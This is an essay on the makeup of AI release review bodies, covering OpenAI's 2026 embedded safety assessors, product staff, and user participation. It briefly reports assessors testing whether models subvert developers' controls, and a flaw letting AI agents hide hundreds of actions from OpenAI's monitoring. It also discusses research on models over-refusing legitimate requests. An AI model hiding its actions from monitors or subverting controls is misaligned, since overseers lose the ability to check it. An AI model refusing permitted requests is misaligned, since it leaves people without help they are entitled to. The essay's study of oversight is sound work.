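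On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent assessors, shortly after Anthropic made a similar promise. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wanted assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI announced the first four agreements on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors also published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

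| Assessor | What it assesses | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader review of monitoring is not yet final | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records |
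| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without a published definition |

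The terms for publication also differ. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

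Transluce controls the text of its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can delay a release, will receive the full version, and Transluce can also bring it disputes about access. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work. These terms don't give either assessor a vote on whether a model is released.

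### Whether the agreements meet the September pledge

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

Other researchers were more critical. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and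 that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that METR's assessment covers less than METR proposed in October.

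Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI fired that month, had anticipated the problem. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged the company to keep Altman's promise and not to use their dismissal as a reason to restrict outside auditors. They have a dispute with their former employer, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, but the published terms support their concern about narrower access.

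These limits weaken the specialists' answer to the charge of insularity. Schuett reports a criticism of the three lines, which is that people who oversee risk may not realise that they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them. An assessor who speaks to staff from an approved list, about an agreed set of models, has the same problem even if everyone acts in good faith.

Time is another constraint. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's team has four months, which is much better, but its subject is also much wider.

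### Audits as an obligation

OpenAI presents the assessments partly as a way to meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits.

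With a yearly audit, an outsider would examine the company regularly, whether or not the company wanted it. The audit would still miss a lot at a company that releases several models a year. Schuett describes external audits as snapshots by people who may lack context, and recommends them in addition to internal audit.

The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor has to check. Schuett distinguishes a compliance audit, which compares a company's conduct with laws, standards or principles, from a risk audit, which looks for new dangers. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance with its Preparedness Framework could find every procedure in order without considering harm below the framework's threshold.

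### Everyday harm and shared blind spots

The four remits of November 2026 don't include everyday harm to users as a subject in its own right. Apollo would find little in the earlier example of a chat assistant that guesses a date wrongly on a disability benefit form, because the assistant is not subverting anyone. METR and Goodfire are studying how models behave and what happens inside them during training, not what later happens to a user's benefit claim.

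Transluce comes closest, since a model that manipulates people can harm them in an ordinary conversation. But Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulation, which does not include wrong guesses. Its follow-up, planned for early 2027, may be more relevant because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform release decisions.

Earlier outside testing had a similar focus. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Specialists can protect ordinary users, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, but the harm in that case came through a security flaw, which is what CAISI was looking for.

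This makes the objection about shared blind spots more serious. AI safety is a small field whose members move between the organisations that build models and those that check them. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, and Apollo had already done joint research with the company it now assesses. Ten people with similar training may overlook the same thing. Schuett and colleagues warn that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most, and argue that a diverse board is more likely to notice unprecedented risks. They want members with technical, ethical and legal expertise, and members who represent historically marginalised communities.

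On severe harm, specialists can fairly reply that outsiders with much the same training do find things that insiders miss. In their summer pilot, METR and Redwood found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, CNA reported. The four new assessors also use different methods, so one may catch what another misses.

Specialists can argue that another body should deal with everyday harm. Few people understand biological weapons, and working on a chatbot's tone would leave them less time for a danger that nobody can reverse, whereas a company can withdraw a bad update within days. Specialists can also point out that a company may ignore the experts it already has, as when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

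This division of labour is reasonable if the other body exists and can stop a launch. At OpenAI, the outside well-being specialists only advise, and the launch review has no published rules. Withdrawing an update also does not help a claimant who has already lost three months of benefits because of it.

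## The case for including product staff

Many everyday harms depend on the product a company builds around a model. Product staff usually know best who uses that product, what its features do and what the company can still change before launch. A review body without this knowledge may approve a harmful product or hold back a useful one.

### What a model evaluation leaves out

An evaluation shows how a model responds to the inputs that testers choose. Suppose a model scores well on medical questions that doctors wrote in clear English. The product manager of a health app knows that many users dictate their questions in a second language, often at night while caring for a sick child. The score, though correct, may be a poor guide to how well the app will serve them.

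*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between technical and product staff, based on interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies who had worked on AI fairness with colleagues in other roles. Participants reported that data scientists and engineers mostly judged a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers understood customers' concerns better but often couldn't turn them into a test. Only three of the 23 were product managers, and all the participants already cared about fairness, so it is unclear how typical their experience is.

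Support tickets can be an unreliable source of information about harm. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI products, found that teams often rely on customer support for feedback about harm, although companies rarely design those channels for it. If a support form's only categories are billing, login and crashes, a mother whose son stopped taking his medicine on a chatbot's advice may have nowhere obvious to report it.

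Product staff can also help a review body work out which safeguards are possible before a launch date. In the February 2026 Google podcast episode *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, Ferreira, a technical lead on the safety team for Google's Gemini models, described how long fixes take. Engineers can block the exact wording of a harmful request very quickly, but a small change in wording gets around the block. Narrowly targeted training takes a couple of hours, plus a couple more to deploy, while a broader patch takes weeks.

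Suppose testers discover a week before launch that an app gives dangerous advice about fasting. An engineer can tell the review body that retraining the model would delay the launch but adding a filter would not. The product manager may add that the app could launch without its diet feature, which few people asked for. The review body then has more options than launching the app as it is or postponing it.

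### One model, two products

A company might release the same model in two ways. One is a developer interface, which lets other firms send text to the model, receive its answers and build their own products. The other is a companion app, in which a friendly character talks aloud with one person every day and remembers what that person says. Tests of whether the model knows how to make a weapon would give much the same result for both. The developer interface may even be more dangerous in that respect, because an attacker can use it to send thousands of automated requests.

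The companion app adds risks that the bare interface does not have:

| Risk | How it could happen | Who in the company would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | A widower talks to the character for five hours a day and stops seeing his friends | The product manager, from usage data; user researchers, from interviews |
| Exposed secrets | The character mentions a woman's pregnancy aloud while her partner is in the room | Engineers who built the memory and voice features; privacy staff |
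| Lasting errors | The app stores a false claim that a man's sister stole from him, and the character brings it up for months | Memory engineers; support staff, if he complains |
| Children in adult conversations | A 13-year-old enters a false birth date and the character flirts with her | Staff responsible for age checks; support staff, when a parent writes in |
| Loss of the companion | An update changes the character's personality and distresses people who were attached to it | The product manager who planned the update; support staff afterwards |

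A business customer could build the same companion through the API. The risks would then arise in that firm's product. Its product manager would know about them, but the model's developer might never learn that the app had a memory.

Safety specialists could think of most of these risks. They are less likely to know whether memory is on by default, whether people can find the button that deletes it, or how many children get past the age check. These details matter to the release decision because turning on memory for every user is a much bigger step than offering it to 500 adult volunteers.

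According to Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, people who work on conversational systems also have persistent trouble assessing emotional manipulation and inappropriate tone with existing tools, and want tests that cover whole conversations. Ferreira pointed out that the same model needs different rules in different settings, since a hospital may need detailed answers about medical procedures that a company should not show to a child.

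The knowledge argument is weakest for a completely new product. Before the companion app launches, it has no support tickets or usage data, so its product manager has to guess from similar products. She may guess better than someone who has never worked on such a product, but the review body should treat her view as a forecast.

### What refusals cost users

Product staff are also well placed to notice over-refusal, when a model turns down legitimate requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. That person could be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. A review body that considers only the explosives might count a refusal as a success, but product managers hear from users with legitimate requests that were refused, such as a teacher preparing a lesson.

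Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how refusals affect users' later engagement without running an experiment on them. Language models vary their answers somewhat at random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev used this variation to compare what people did next in two public collections of chat logs covering 15 models. For about half of the models with precise enough data, a refusal reduced later engagement by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no distinguishable effect.

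These figures measure lost business better than they measure harm to users. Someone who leaves after a refusal may have quickly found the answer elsewhere, or may have gone without medical information they needed. Continued use is also ambiguous. Refusals seemed to increase engagement with one model, which Kireyev traced to persistent users retrying the same request. A company that judges an assistant by return visits, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT, could mistake these users' frustration for satisfaction.

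Counting explicit refusals can miss other replies that fail to help. *EmoRSS* (2026) examined how two small open models answered 128 harmless requests from people who expressed strong emotions. One model gave a substantive answer to 98 and the other to 110. Some of the remaining replies acknowledged the person's feelings without dealing with the request. *EmoRSS* also tested a way to reduce these failures, which raised the figures to 112 and 119. However, one model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 0.52% to 2.08%, while the other's did not change. A review body for a companion app, where many people write when they are upset, would need to see both results.

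The wording of a refusal is partly a matter of product design. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. So better wording can't fully make up for a model that refuses too often.

Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a refusal was right. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in people's views of what it should have done, while whether the motive behind the request was harmless or harmful explained less than 0.1%. Product staff can use users' reactions to learn which refusals annoy people, but they need someone else to judge which requests are dangerous.

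Safety researchers can also recognise over-refusal without a product manager's help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) proposed training models to give as much help as is safe instead of choosing between full compliance and outright refusal. For the firework question, that might mean general safety information without instructions for a bomb. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, co-wrote the paper.

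In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that this approach made answers safer and substantially more helpful than those of o3, an earlier model it had trained to refuse. The company assessed its own method, and the two models differed in other ways, but it also reported gains in controlled internal experiments. Product staff may therefore be more useful for showing where refusals hurt people than for working out how to fix the problem.

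### Product managers who work on safety

Some people are both product staff and safety staff, so companies do not always have to choose between the two. Parker Barnes, Ferreira's colleague on the podcast, is a product manager for the safety of Gemini and of Google's image and video generators. He works with policies from the company's trust and safety teams on what the models must not produce, such as instructions for building bombs. He said that safety in his work also includes Google's framework for extreme risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

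Before a launch, Barnes's team uses automated red teaming, which is software that searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. Some of these inputs are deliberate attacks, and others imitate ordinary questions from users. After launch, the team looks at ratings, written comments and social media. Barnes called these a "very partial glimpse" of what people experience. Conversations can be very long and continue over several sessions, so even someone reading the logs may lack the context to understand them.

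Barnes, a product manager with a safety job, recommended checking how often filters block harmless material and watching for sudden changes in the share of material they block. If that share jumps from 5% to 10%, something has probably changed. This is a practical way to detect over-refusal.

He also acknowledged that the pressure to ship quickly is everywhere, and that someone just trying to ship a great product would find it hard to follow all the risks safety researchers discuss. That supports the specialists' argument that an ordinary product manager is not qualified to judge severe harm.

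Google has at least one more product employee in this field. Convo AI World's *AI Content Moderation with Google's Ninny Wan* introduces Wan as a product lead and lists "cross-functional safety review boards and product launch evaluations" among the interview's topics. Product staff may therefore take part in some of Google's reviews, but the list doesn't show how much influence they have. Barnes described preparing, monitoring and repairing releases, not approving them.

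### Who can delay a launch

People who work on AI ethics tend to see product managers as powerful. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. Product managers controlled the time, money and staff that the interviewees needed, for example to replace a biased dataset. They were usually receptive in principle but resisted advice that would delay a launch. The ethics staff generally couldn't require a change, and senior executives were reluctant to defend them when their work got in the way of a product.

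One interviewee left his company partly because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it. Advice was easier to follow when it came early in a product's development. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or other concerns, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

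*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) concluded that product managers see themselves more as "guardrails", who uphold standards set by senior management, than as "gatekeepers", who decide what ships. The paper drew on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada.

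Unclear responsibility was a large part of the problem. In the survey, 77% said uncertainty about what responsible use meant was a challenge for them or their team. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, assumed other teams were dealing with it. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If his colleagues assume the same about him, a risk can go unexamined through every stage of a launch.

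The two studies may disagree partly because they asked different people. An ethics adviser sees a product manager refuse to move a deadline, while the product manager knows an executive set it. Each also has a reason to hold someone else responsible. Google funded the study by Smith and colleagues. Only about half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and few are likely to have released a frontier model, since many worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail.

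If the ethics staff are right, keeping product managers off a review body would remove little commercial pressure, because they would still influence budgets, schedules and the launch review. The body would also lose their knowledge. If the product managers' own account is more accurate, giving them a seat would add knowledge but little resistance to a launch date that the chief executive wants to keep.

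### Staff who are paid to ship

The main objection to including product managers is that their careers depend on launches. One product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The problem isn't limited to product managers. More than 120 of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' 2026 review mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. Leaders frequently pushed back when that work would cost money or delay a launch.

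Commercial staff do sometimes take risk into account. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners used a structured method to compare ideas for AI products alongside their business goals. Ethical risks often took precedence, and the group rejected some ideas mainly because of them. But rejecting an idea in a meeting is much easier than rejecting a finished product that has already been advertised, so the study is better evidence for involving product staff early than for trusting them with the final decision.

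A company could let product staff advise but not vote, to try to keep their knowledge while limiting their conflict of interest. The companion app's product manager would explain how memory works and answer questions, then leave before the review body reached its conclusion. At OpenAI, even full members of the Safety Advisory Group have no guaranteed vote, so the main difference between membership and this advisory role would be whether she stayed for the final discussion.

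There is some evidence that joint discussion helps. A product manager in Deng and colleagues' 2023 study turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations, where staff compared the model's error rates with what the product needed and agreed on fairness requirements. Participants thought such meetings improved cooperation, but the researchers did not measure whether the products became fairer. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed could raise concerns but lacked authority, and product teams sometimes acknowledged their concerns and then did nothing. A product manager is less likely to be powerless in such discussions because she also influences the product outside them.

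The company could go further by having her report to the head of safety, who would also decide her pay and promotion. She could then recommend a delay without disappointing her own manager. For much the same reason, the three lines of defence model separates risk staff from the people they check.

There is little evidence for moving product managers to the safety department, and some of it suggests a drawback. Many of the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study belonged to dedicated teams outside product development, and they depended on personal relationships to get anything done. Frequent reorganisations broke those relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and struggled to find out what colleagues had already tried. A product manager who moves to the safety department may become more independent but gradually lose the familiarity with the product that was the reason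 for including her. Barnes is an example of a product manager who specialises in safety, but he did not discuss who he reports to or how Google judges his performance.

Putting safety measures in product managers' performance targets has the most evidence. Smith and colleagues asked about eight responsible practices, including privacy protection, audits and tests for bias. People whose employers offered clear incentives were more likely to report six of the eight, after the researchers accounted for company size and industry. The link with incentives was strongest for work that needs money and cooperation, such as audits. It was not statistically significant for protecting private data or for documenting models and datasets, which one person can often do alone.

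Three other conditions were each associated with all eight practices: leadership commitment, principles and formal policies. The largest association was between having a policy on generative AI and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Smith and colleagues write that such a policy made this testing 14 times more likely, but their figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did this testing, a 14-fold increase in the odds would raise the share to just over 40%, which is between eight and nine times as many.

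The survey can't show that incentives or policies caused the difference. A company that cares about safety may introduce both incentives and audits, and respondents may overstate how responsible they are. None of the eight practices was delaying a launch, so the survey doesn't show whether a bonus for safety would persuade a product manager to miss a deadline. Better evidence would be hard to find in the existing research, since only two of the 161 studies in the 2026 review included controlled experiments.

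A few signs suggest that performance targets affect daily work. The same review cites studies in which some employees' targets included documenting model tests well, which motivated them to keep doing this tedious job. In the 2023 interviews, by contrast, most organisations left fairness work out of annual evaluations, and a few self-motivated people did it, sometimes in their spare time.

Targets can also encourage people to improve the number instead of the product. When ethics staff introduced tests for unequal performance, some engineers asked what score would be enough, and often there was no clear answer. If the companion app's manager were offered a bonus for reducing complaints about dependence, she could earn it by making the app safer or by making the complaint form harder to find. The company could instead reward her for completing tests that safety staff chose before development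 began, and let those staff judge the results.

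## The case for including users

A product manager can tell a review body a good deal about users, but she works for the company, and users can't remove her. There are two arguments for giving users their own place on the review body. One is that they know of harms that experts and staff miss. The other is that people who bear a risk deserve a say in whether to take it, even if their say doesn't improve the decision. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) call these the instrumental and normative reasons for participation in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. People often make both arguments at once, but the two lead to different choices about who should take part and how much power that person needs.

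### Which users each argument calls for

Suppose a company changes its chat assistant so that answers appear one word at a time. Sighted testers like the change, but a blind tester finds that her screen reader, which reads the page aloud, starts again from the top whenever a new word appears. She can explain the fault in a minute, whereas the company would have learned almost nothing if she had only given a low rating. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* makes a similar case for consulting people who rely on assistive technology. It advises companies to look for atypical users, whereas user research usually concentrates on average ones.

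The company would do better to find this tester by asking an organisation for blind people or searching its own complaints than by sampling users at random. If one user in 500 relies on a screen reader, a random panel of ten has about a 2% chance of including one. The tester doesn't need a vote, because engineers can reproduce the fault once she has described it.

Now suppose the engineers already know about the fault, and the company wants to launch anyway and fix it in three months. The tester has nothing new to tell them. By the fairness argument, blind users still deserve a say, because they will go those three months without a working assistant. But one blind user picked by the company can't agree to the delay on behalf of the others. Only a fair sample of blind users, or a delegate whom they chose and can remove, could do that. The delegate would also need some power over the outcome,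 because if the company can ignore her, it is only informing blind users of its decision.

One objection is that users already have a say because they can stop using the product. This is reasonable when they know the risk and have a good alternative, but weaker when someone learns weeks later that the assistant put a wrong date on a benefits form.

For severe harm, the fairness argument gives non-users at least as strong a claim to a say as users. A pandemic that began with a model's help would kill people whether or not they had an account, and those without one would have had none of the benefits. This may be a reason for legislatures to set the acceptable level of risk. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues argue that exercises run by private organisations can't replace democratic politics, where decision-makers are accountable to citizens as holders of rights.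 The fairness argument for users is strongest where the harm falls mainly on them, as with dependence on a companion app.

### Consultation without power

The two arguments also have different histories. Birhane and colleagues trace participatory methods to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers wanted workers to have more control over their pay, tasks and the technology they used. Large American companies adopted participatory design in the same period to make better office products at lower cost, which didn't require the participants to benefit.

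Most AI projects that call themselves participatory are closer to the American version. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers about such projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example by commenting on what information it used. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Of the 68 that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

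None of the projects let participants decide that AI was the wrong solution, the closest equivalent to refusing a release. This is partly because the review covered only projects that had already set out to build AI. Most of the papers came from computing conferences, so they are better evidence about research than about what large companies do before a launch.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which involving people makes a project look more legitimate without giving them real influence. An AI company could do this by inviting twenty users to a workshop, ignoring what they said and mentioning the workshop in its launch announcement. Birhane and colleagues give a much more serious example from the 1920s, when British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy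 from the chiefs' involvement.

Some of the people Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that limited participation is better than none. One acknowledged that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can take the place of a better one. They recommend deciding in advance how much authority participants will have. For instance, a company could announce before a release meeting that participating users may delay a new feature by up to 30 days but can't block the model. Outsiders could then check whether the company kept its word.

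Users' lack of power weakens the fairness argument more than the knowledge argument. The blind tester's report is useful even if she has no vote, as long as someone acts on it. But companies have reasons not to ask users. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) points out that firms answer mainly to shareholders, and that a community advisory board can expose them to public criticism and regulators' attention. Partnership on AI adds that consultation can uncover serious harms that a team must then deal with and can no longer claim not to know about.

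Users may also need help to take part. Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said participants struggled to discuss design choices until someone explained how the technology worked and what each choice would do. Medical review boards have to give their lay members similar help. A user who only reports what went wrong needs much less explanation than one who votes on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

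### Unpaid work

Users already do a lot of work for AI companies, often without noticing. Sloane and colleagues give the example of reCAPTCHA, in which people label photographs by solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Clicks, ratings and corrections can similarly improve a model. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who take part.

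A seat on a review body could add to this work. To help the company improve its product, a claimant might spend three evenings reading test results and lose a day's wages attending a meeting. Suresh and colleagues worry that such demands fall on people who already have little time or influence.

Companies can answer most of this objection by paying participants properly, but a participant who relies on the fee may hesitate to oppose a launch. Companies could reduce that pressure by setting the fee in advance, paying it regardless of what the participant says, and letting an outside organisation decide whether the participant stays.

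### Choosing representatives for a billion people

If a model has a billion users, each member of a 1,000-person panel represents a million people. Those people include programmers, lonely teenagers and farmers asking about crop disease, who may agree on very little.

Suresh and colleagues argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected people can shape a general-purpose model, partly because companies control the model and partly because it isn't tied to a particular setting. A teacher can draw on her years in the classroom to say whether a tutoring tool should give a struggling pupil the answer, but she has to imagine every possible use to say whether an AI model should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions.

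Their solution is to involve people closer to where the technology is used. They propose a layer of shared data, tests and rules for a whole field, which would sit between the general model and each application. Bodies such as nonprofits, unions or local governments would run it. In one of their hypothetical cases, doctors want software that transcribes appointments. Patient organisations collect recordings of accents and dialects and identify the harms to test for. Patients and staff at each clinic then decide whether they want the tool. The clinics share the test results, so they don't each have to repeat the testing.

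This approach gives people more influence over the use of a model than over its release, because the developer would normally have released the general model before the clinics made their choice. Patient organisations could affect the release if the developer agreed to run their tests beforehand, or if enough hospitals refused to buy a model that had failed those tests. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that adding layers makes it harder to say who is responsible for harm.

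A company can apply the same idea more directly to its own consumer products. Users could join the launch review of a particular feature, such as a companion app's memory, where it is much clearer who is affected and what they need to know. The company would still have to choose among several kinds of user representatives.

| Possible representative | Knowledge of harm | Claim to speak for other users |
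|---|---|---|
| A user harmed by an earlier version | Detailed, but often about one kind of harm | Weak, unless other users chose her |
| A random sample of users | Good for common problems, poor for rare ones | Strong, if most people accept the invitation |
| A delegate from a patients' group or union | Covers many members' experiences | Strong for members who can replace her, weaker for everyone else |
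| A teacher or psychiatrist | Can recognise patterns across many cases | Weak, because users didn't choose them |
| A model trained on users' preferences | Limited to what people preferred when asked | Weak, because users can't question it or hold it to account |

Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random sample of users, because people with strong feelings are more likely to come forward. Some did so to protest when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

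Some projects in Delgado and colleagues' review used trained models in place of people. One interviewee had worked on a system for allocating resources, in which participants compared pairs of options so that a model could learn their priorities. Some favoured resources near their own homes at first, but as they made the comparisons they began to wonder whether poverty and income should matter too. By the end, many had quite different priorities. A model trained on their early answers would have represented views they no longer held, while a human representative could have changed her mind along with them.

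### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, have tested whether a sample of the public can write the rules for a model. Anthropic trains its models partly through Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to guide the model's answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing the company's list with one from the public.

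The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and each could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. After the researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant, offensive and nonsensical statements, 275 remained.

To choose among the statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, they multiplied together the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A statement with 99% support in one group and 50% in the other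 would score about 0.5 and fail, even if the first group were much larger.

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, including disability, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics.

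These results give the knowledge argument some support, because ordinary people asked for something Anthropic's list had not specifically covered, and the resulting model improved in a related area. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) still described that question as uninvestigated. Disability is also a need most people can imagine, but a general sample would be much less likely to think of a specific problem such as a screen reader that keeps starting again.

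*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers the exercise a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection, since a larger group can't simply outvote a smaller one. But it only protects groups that the software detects, and here the software found two. Blind people spread across both groups could still lose every vote on an issue that mattered mainly to them.

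Another problem, according to Suresh and colleagues, is that the company's staff kept control of the process and left out the more controversial principles. Requiring broad agreement avoids imposing one group's view on another, but it leaves the hardest disagreements for someone else to settle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

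The participants could decide rules of behaviour for an experimental model, but not whether Anthropic released a model. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the means to report it. They would presumably have removed a demand to postpone a launch for the same reason.

### OpenAI's public input and outside advisers

OpenAI funded experimental projects through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants. According to Suresh and colleagues, many developed ways to turn public input into representative statements. Some recruited representative samples of the public, and others worked with particular communities or regions. Participants voted online, discussed questions in chat rooms, or joined focus groups and interviews. Several projects used language models to run the discussions or summarise the results.

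Many of the projects gave no explicit guidance on how anyone should use what they produced. Suresh and colleagues therefore class most of this work as consultation in terms of what participants could change. The grants helped develop methods that a company could use before a release, but they didn't give participants a role in any release.

In 2025 OpenAI also asked for public input on its Model Spec, where a successful suggestion would change a rule for how its models behave. Such an exercise could affect a release decision only if the company agreed beforehand to wait for the result and said what result would stop the launch. The same conditions apply to Meta's community forums.

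OpenAI's network of outside red teamers, announced in September 2023, is closer to release decisions because its members look for harmful capabilities in new systems. But OpenAI recruits them for their expertise, and its development team decides what to do with their findings. The specialists on OpenAI's well-being council also only advise. Both groups may serve the knowledge argument well, but they do little for the fairness argument because users can't choose or remove their members.

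### How users appear in companies' safety documents

For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) collected 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by July 2025. They searched each company's website for terms such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", then studied what the documents covered and how they presented it.

The documents give users some duties. Google's policy on prohibited uses restricts what they may do with its models, and another Google document raises the concern that they may trust a system too much. The documents also treat users as a source of feedback that helps companies improve their models after release. De and colleagues concluded that the documents spread responsibility for safety among companies, users and governments, while the companies kept the power to set priorities. It remained unclear who would answer for actual harm.

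Two of the documents nevertheless contain versions of the fairness argument. OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in its development. It presented gradual release as a way to involve them, because they could then speak from experience. This is a reasonable way to learn about harm, but people get their say only after the company has exposed them to the risk. Google wrote that leaving certain highly contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic", although it preferred self-regulation or co-regulation in the vast majority of cases.

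The analysis shows how three companies describe users in public, not how they treat users in internal meetings. A company could consult users before every launch and never write about it. The method also relies on interpretation by researchers who approached the documents with a critical view of corporate power. The documents predate the incidents and new safeguards of 2026, so the companies may describe users' role differently now.

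### People a seat for users would miss

Children use chatbots but usually can't join the bodies that oversee chatbots. Anthropic's exercise included only adults. An interviewee who worked on social welfare told Delgado and colleagues that the children affected by a project had no agency because the law didn't let them make decisions. In another project, educators were asked to play the part of children when designing how a robot should behave.

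Parents could speak for teenage users, but their interests can differ from their children's. A mother may want a companion app to report what her 15-year-old daughter tells it, but the daughter may stop confiding in anyone if it does. A company could interview teenagers separately, with their parents' consent, and present their views alongside the parents'.

People in crisis are even harder to include. Someone having a psychotic episode can't be expected to assess a chatbot update, and taking part could make the episode worse. A person who has recovered could describe how the chatbot responded and what might have helped. But a company that listens only to people who have recovered will miss the cases that ended worst. Bereaved relatives and emergency psychiatrists may know more about those.

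Birhane and colleagues note that participatory projects typically exclude the people who are worst off, including those with low literacy, little time or no connection to the right networks. An open invitation on a company's website would probably exclude them too, so the company would need to recruit through shelters, clinics or advice centres and pay people for their time.

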